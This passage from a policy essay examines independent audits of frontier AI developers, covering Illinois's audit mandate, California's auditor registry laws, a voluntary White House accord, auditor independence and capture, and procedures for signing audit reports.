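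More access also protects against the honest mistake of assuming that the whole company is like the part the auditor examined. D might give her its best-known product, which has good filters, while its researchers use an unfiltered version that has access to the company's servers. Or she might find that the public service is secure without knowing that the weights are stored on a poorly protected research machine, from which a thief could take them and run the model without D's safeguards. An audit report should therefore list the models and systems the auditor didn't examine.

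### What Illinois requires

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring independent audits. A large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois's law forbids either side from having a financial interest in the other, and forbids payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Gujarat's ordinary auditors misreported even though they needed a certificate from the regulator, which could cancel it for a false report. Illinois would probably have to amend its law to assign auditors, since the law makes the developer responsible for hiring one.

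The auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with one section of the Act, which covers the safety framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of risk from internal use and the ban on misleading statements. Incident reports and the disclosure statement come under other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check them. She may still examine how the developer handles incidents, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to them, and the developer has to follow its framework. If D promised in its framework to log every security alert, she can check whether it did, but she doesn't have to check whether D reported every incident to the state on time.

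Her report must also assess D's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real power, and must explain her methods and any conflicts of interest.

The public gets a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The state also gets a redacted copy, and the audit provision entitles the agency and the Attorney General to nothing fuller even when they ask to see the report. Another part of the Act exempts any unredacted report the agency holds from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some. The Attorney General might get one through an investigation. It would be simpler for the law to give officials the full report under the confidentiality rules that already cover incident reports.

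The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The developer must publish within 30 days of receiving the report, so a developer that expects an unfavorable one has a reason not to hurry the auditor.

### California's auditor laws and the White House accord

California's governor approved two laws on 9 September 2026. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), one creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors from the registry.

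The other law, GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows, concerns "independent verification organizations". Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that it asks a state agency to convene working groups, which will set standards and procedures for these organisations. An earlier version, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, covered two kinds of audit: checks that an AI system complies with state law, and assessments against an advanced safety standard. (Virginia has ordered a study of whether to license such auditors.)

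California doesn't require D to have an audit. If D wants one, it chooses and pays a registered auditor and receives her report, and the official summary of AB 1405 mentions no duty to publish it. According to the summary, the auditor must avoid interests and relationships that would impair her independence, and she can't look for a job with D during the audit. A stricter earlier version would have barred her from working for D for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing D if she had worked there in the previous 12 months. Waiting periods like these matter in a small field, where an auditor's next employer is quite likely to be a company she has audited.

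At the federal level, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump called it morally binding, but according to NDTV Profit it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. A court therefore cannot make a company accept a particular auditor, show her a particular record or publish her findings. A promise to have an external auditor could mean three weeks of testing at AAL-1 or several years inside the company. The six companies could strengthen that promise by publishing their contracts with the auditor, including who selected her, what she may examine and who receives the full report.

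### Too expensive, too secret and too few auditors

Cost is the weakest objection to auditing large developers. An AAL-2 audit for $1 million would take 0.2 percent of the revenue of a company that makes $500 million a year, though staff time and release delays could cost more. A state that worries about this can ask for a narrower compliance review, in which the auditor checks only the computing total, the number of planned and completed tests, and whether each required document exists. Such a review would have caught both of D's omissions if the auditor had traced from D's source records, but it wouldn't assess the quality of the tests.

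The state would also have to pay to run the registry. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) cites an estimate, made for an earlier version of the bill, that this would cost the responsible agency $5 million to $10 million a year, more than the cost of several AAL-1 audits.

Companies have a stronger argument about secrecy, because a thorough audit exposes their weights and test records. Illinois lets a developer keep sensitive material on its own premises and forbid the auditor from copying it or taking notes. Companies already show secrets to outsiders under similar restrictions when they negotiate a merger. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have also tried testing inside secure enclaves on AI chips, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

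But a ban on notes goes too far. If the auditor can't keep a record of what she saw, nobody can check her work, and she can't defend her conclusion a year later. D and the auditor could instead keep her notes at D's office, in a safe or on a sealed computer that only she can open.

The shortage of experts is harder to solve because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and some still own shares. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, but that former employees could do narrow technical jobs under them.

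A small market also makes it harder for audit firms to stay independent of their clients. Rules in other fields treat a firm's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. If three firms each audited four developers of equal size and had no other income, each developer would provide 25 percent of its auditor's fees. If one firm audited all 12, each would provide about 8 percent, but no developer could get a second opinion, and poor work by that firm would affect every audit. Central payment largely avoids the independence problem, because a developer that can't withhold the fee has much less power over the firm, however large its share of the firm's fees.

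The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, its witness told legislators that AI auditing had no objective standards yet and that a registry without them would create distrust. Her concern was reasonable, because a registration number looks like a mark of quality. SB 813's working groups may supply the standards before the registry opens. Illinois has less time, because its audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" from 2028, and Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI.

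### Captured auditors and false comfort

Even an auditor with the right skills may come to adopt her client's point of view. Gujarat's reforms are the best answer to this so far, but using government inspectors is even simpler. The developer can't dismiss them, and they can hold security clearances that let them read weapons tests.

Government inspection has its own weaknesses. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits in 1996 because people thought official inspections had failed. But Gujarat's regulator oversees about 20,000 plants, while an agency overseeing a dozen AI developers could visit every one. Hiring would be harder, because AI companies pay engineers far more than a state can. Politicians might also pressure inspectors to be lenient with a local employer or to punish a company they dislike.

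A mixture of private and government auditors seems more practical than either alone. Private auditors could do most of the auditing, and a small government team could repeat part of each audit without warning, as the college engineers did in Gujarat. The team would need only enough experts to rerun a few tests and recount some computing records. It could also look for patterns that a single auditor can't see, such as an audit firm whose clients always pass.

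Even good auditing can't fully prevent false comfort. A clean audit in Illinois will mean that the developer substantially complied with the law and followed the framework it wrote for itself. If the developer committed to little in that framework, it can meet every commitment and still release a dangerous model, and a newspaper may report that the model "passed an independent safety audit".

The auditor can reduce the risk by calling her work a compliance review and stating its level of assurance on the first page, next to what she took on trust. For example, she could write that she examined one model for three weeks and relied on D's account of how it trained the model. She should also say which changes would make her conclusion out of date, such as new weights, a weaker filter or access to a new tool. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse automatically after a material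 change, although nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count as material.

Some readers will still see only the word "audit". The alternative is D's unaudited report, though, which they might also believe.

### When the auditor signs

Auditors can also sign too early. The KPMG India team signed blank work papers while auditing a client, and a Gujarat auditor wrote his conclusion without the evidence when he reported a reading he never took. Illinois requires the lead auditor to sign the audit report, and California requires registered auditors to include a signed and dated statement that they followed the law, but neither requirement prevents an early signature.

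The auditor should therefore go through the same steps as D's chief executive, in an order that keeps the two signatures from getting mixed up:

1. D freezes and signs its report, and the auditor records the digest of that version.
2. Each member of her team signs a work paper only after finishing it, and a reviewer has to open it before signing. Any later change cancels both signatures.
3. D reads a draft of the audit report and may correct factual errors. The auditor keeps the draft, D's comments and her replies.
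4. D's chief executive confirms in writing that she knows of nothing since the first signature that would change D's report.
5. The auditor freezes her report, with the digests of D's report and of the whole file of work papers. The regulator sends a challenge value, and the lead auditor signs.

If D changes its report on the last day, the lead auditor has to decide whether the change affects her conclusion and then sign again. If the work papers have to stay at D's office, she takes a digest of them with her.

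Outside specialists will do much of the audit work, because few audit firms employ experts in biology, computer security and chip accounting. A lead auditor could end up signing off on work she doesn't understand. Each specialist should sign a sub-certification for their own part, and the lead auditor should record how she checked it.

She also needs an honest way to meet a deadline with unfinished work. Illinois should add a delivery date and let her sign a report that lists what she hasn't examined and why. Suppose D took six weeks to hand over its computing records. She could write that she reached no conclusion on the training figure because D supplied the records too late. Financial auditors similarly qualify their opinion or decline to give one when a client withholds evidence. If D had no good reason for refusing to hand over the records, readers would be entitled to assume that they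 were damaging.

The people who repeat the first auditor's tests should also sign, before they see her results. If they already know that she found 2 dangerous answers in 100, they may stop looking after finding two.
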